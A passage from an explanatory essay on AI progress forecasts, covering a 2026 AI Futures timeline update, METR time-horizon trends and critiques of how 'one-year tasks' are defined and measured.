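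Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took the report to mean that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of this speedup in November below 4%. The forecasters all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. This milestone is harder than the automated coder and is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030.

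AI Futures reached its forecast date in several ways. It extended the recent rate of progress in a straight line until AI systems matched the best people's research taste (skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments), which gave a date in 2027. Extending the automation levels that Anthropic reports gave late 2027, and extending Anthropic staff's estimates of their own speedup gave mid-2028.

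The forecasters also kept only the runs of their old model in which AI was already speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November, and the median date in these runs was February 2027. The method makes sense if the 1.7 is right, but it discards more than 96% of the model's runs and relies on combinations of values that the forecasters had thought unlikely. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May, the dates moved later. METR would not be surprised if the overall speedup were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

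The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat a serious possibility as the baseline. The project's changing forecasts also support some caution. Its 2025 model predicted a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028, the December model moved full coding automation to about 2032, and less than a year later the group expected something more capable in 2027. AI progress has since been faster than the December model predicted, so the forecast could now be wrong in either direction.

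None of the simpler methods in the November update extends METR's time-horizon trend. This probably improves the forecast of AI research, since speedup and research taste are closer to what the group wants to predict. But it makes the forecast less informative about plans that last years, because an AI researcher can often learn the result of an experiment within hours or days.

### What would a three-year horizon mean?

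Kwa left open whether a three-year horizon would describe an employee with a manager or someone working alone. If a manager reviews and corrects the work every month, three years of work become something like 36 monthly tasks, and a system with a horizon of a few months might do them all. Without a manager, a mistake in the second month can go uncorrected until the end. Kokotajlo cut the requirement from three years to one, but the meaning of either number depends on whether the system has a manager.

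METR's tasks are self-contained, unlike most work that takes people months. As Kwa points out, different reasonable ways of adding longer tasks could therefore give quite different trends. One suite might consist of ever larger programs to port, like Bun, and another of projects in which colleagues leave and customers change their minds. The same system could do well on a "one-year task" from one suite and badly on a "one-year task" from the other.

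Ngo's idea of dividing up long projects has a similar problem. It works well for a large program with thorough tests, because the tests show whether the parts fit together. Some parts of the charity's plan could also be done separately, such as comparing builders' quotes, but the director's sixteen sittings couldn't be divided among several people.

*Where's my ten-minute AGI?*, a 2025 essay by Anson Ho for Epoch AI, is about why models with time horizons of more than an hour hadn't taken over most ten-minute tasks in the economy. Ho points out that these horizons are measured at a 50% success rate and vary between kinds of work, and that real tasks are bundled together in ways that make it hard to hand over ten minutes of one. METR's horizon also sets a much lower bar than Ngo's t-AGI, which has to beat most experts on most cognitive tasks. Systems with a one-year horizon on software tasks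 could likewise leave most one-year jobs to people.

Naam reports data from inside AI companies in which models complete tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. OpenAI's figure includes his upward adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times newcomers instead of experts. If the gap stayed at 33 times, it would delay every date by five doublings, or 20 months at the current rate. A widening gap would delay the dates further.

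Other tasks are much easier than METR's. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on large software tasks whose results are easy to check, and that a factor well above 100 is plausible. The author had expected a factor of about 4.

The estimates for software work that is easy to check and for everyday work inside an AI company differ by a factor of 660. This figure is very rough because the estimates come from different models and success rates. But 660 is more than nine doublings, while going from 16 hours to a working year takes only seven. The kind of task therefore matters more than two years of progress at the current rate, and a forecast date for "one-year tasks" means little unless the forecaster specifies the tasks.

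The forecast's later milestone, an AI system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, is the most relevant to plans like the director's. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance that it arrives before 2028. By definition, such a system would choose the clinic's site and manage the project as well as the best people. The December model predicts this milestone mainly from skill at AI research, and its authors call the step from that skill to general ability very rough. Even if such a system appeared at the end of 2027, its first three-year plan would not finish until the end of 2030.
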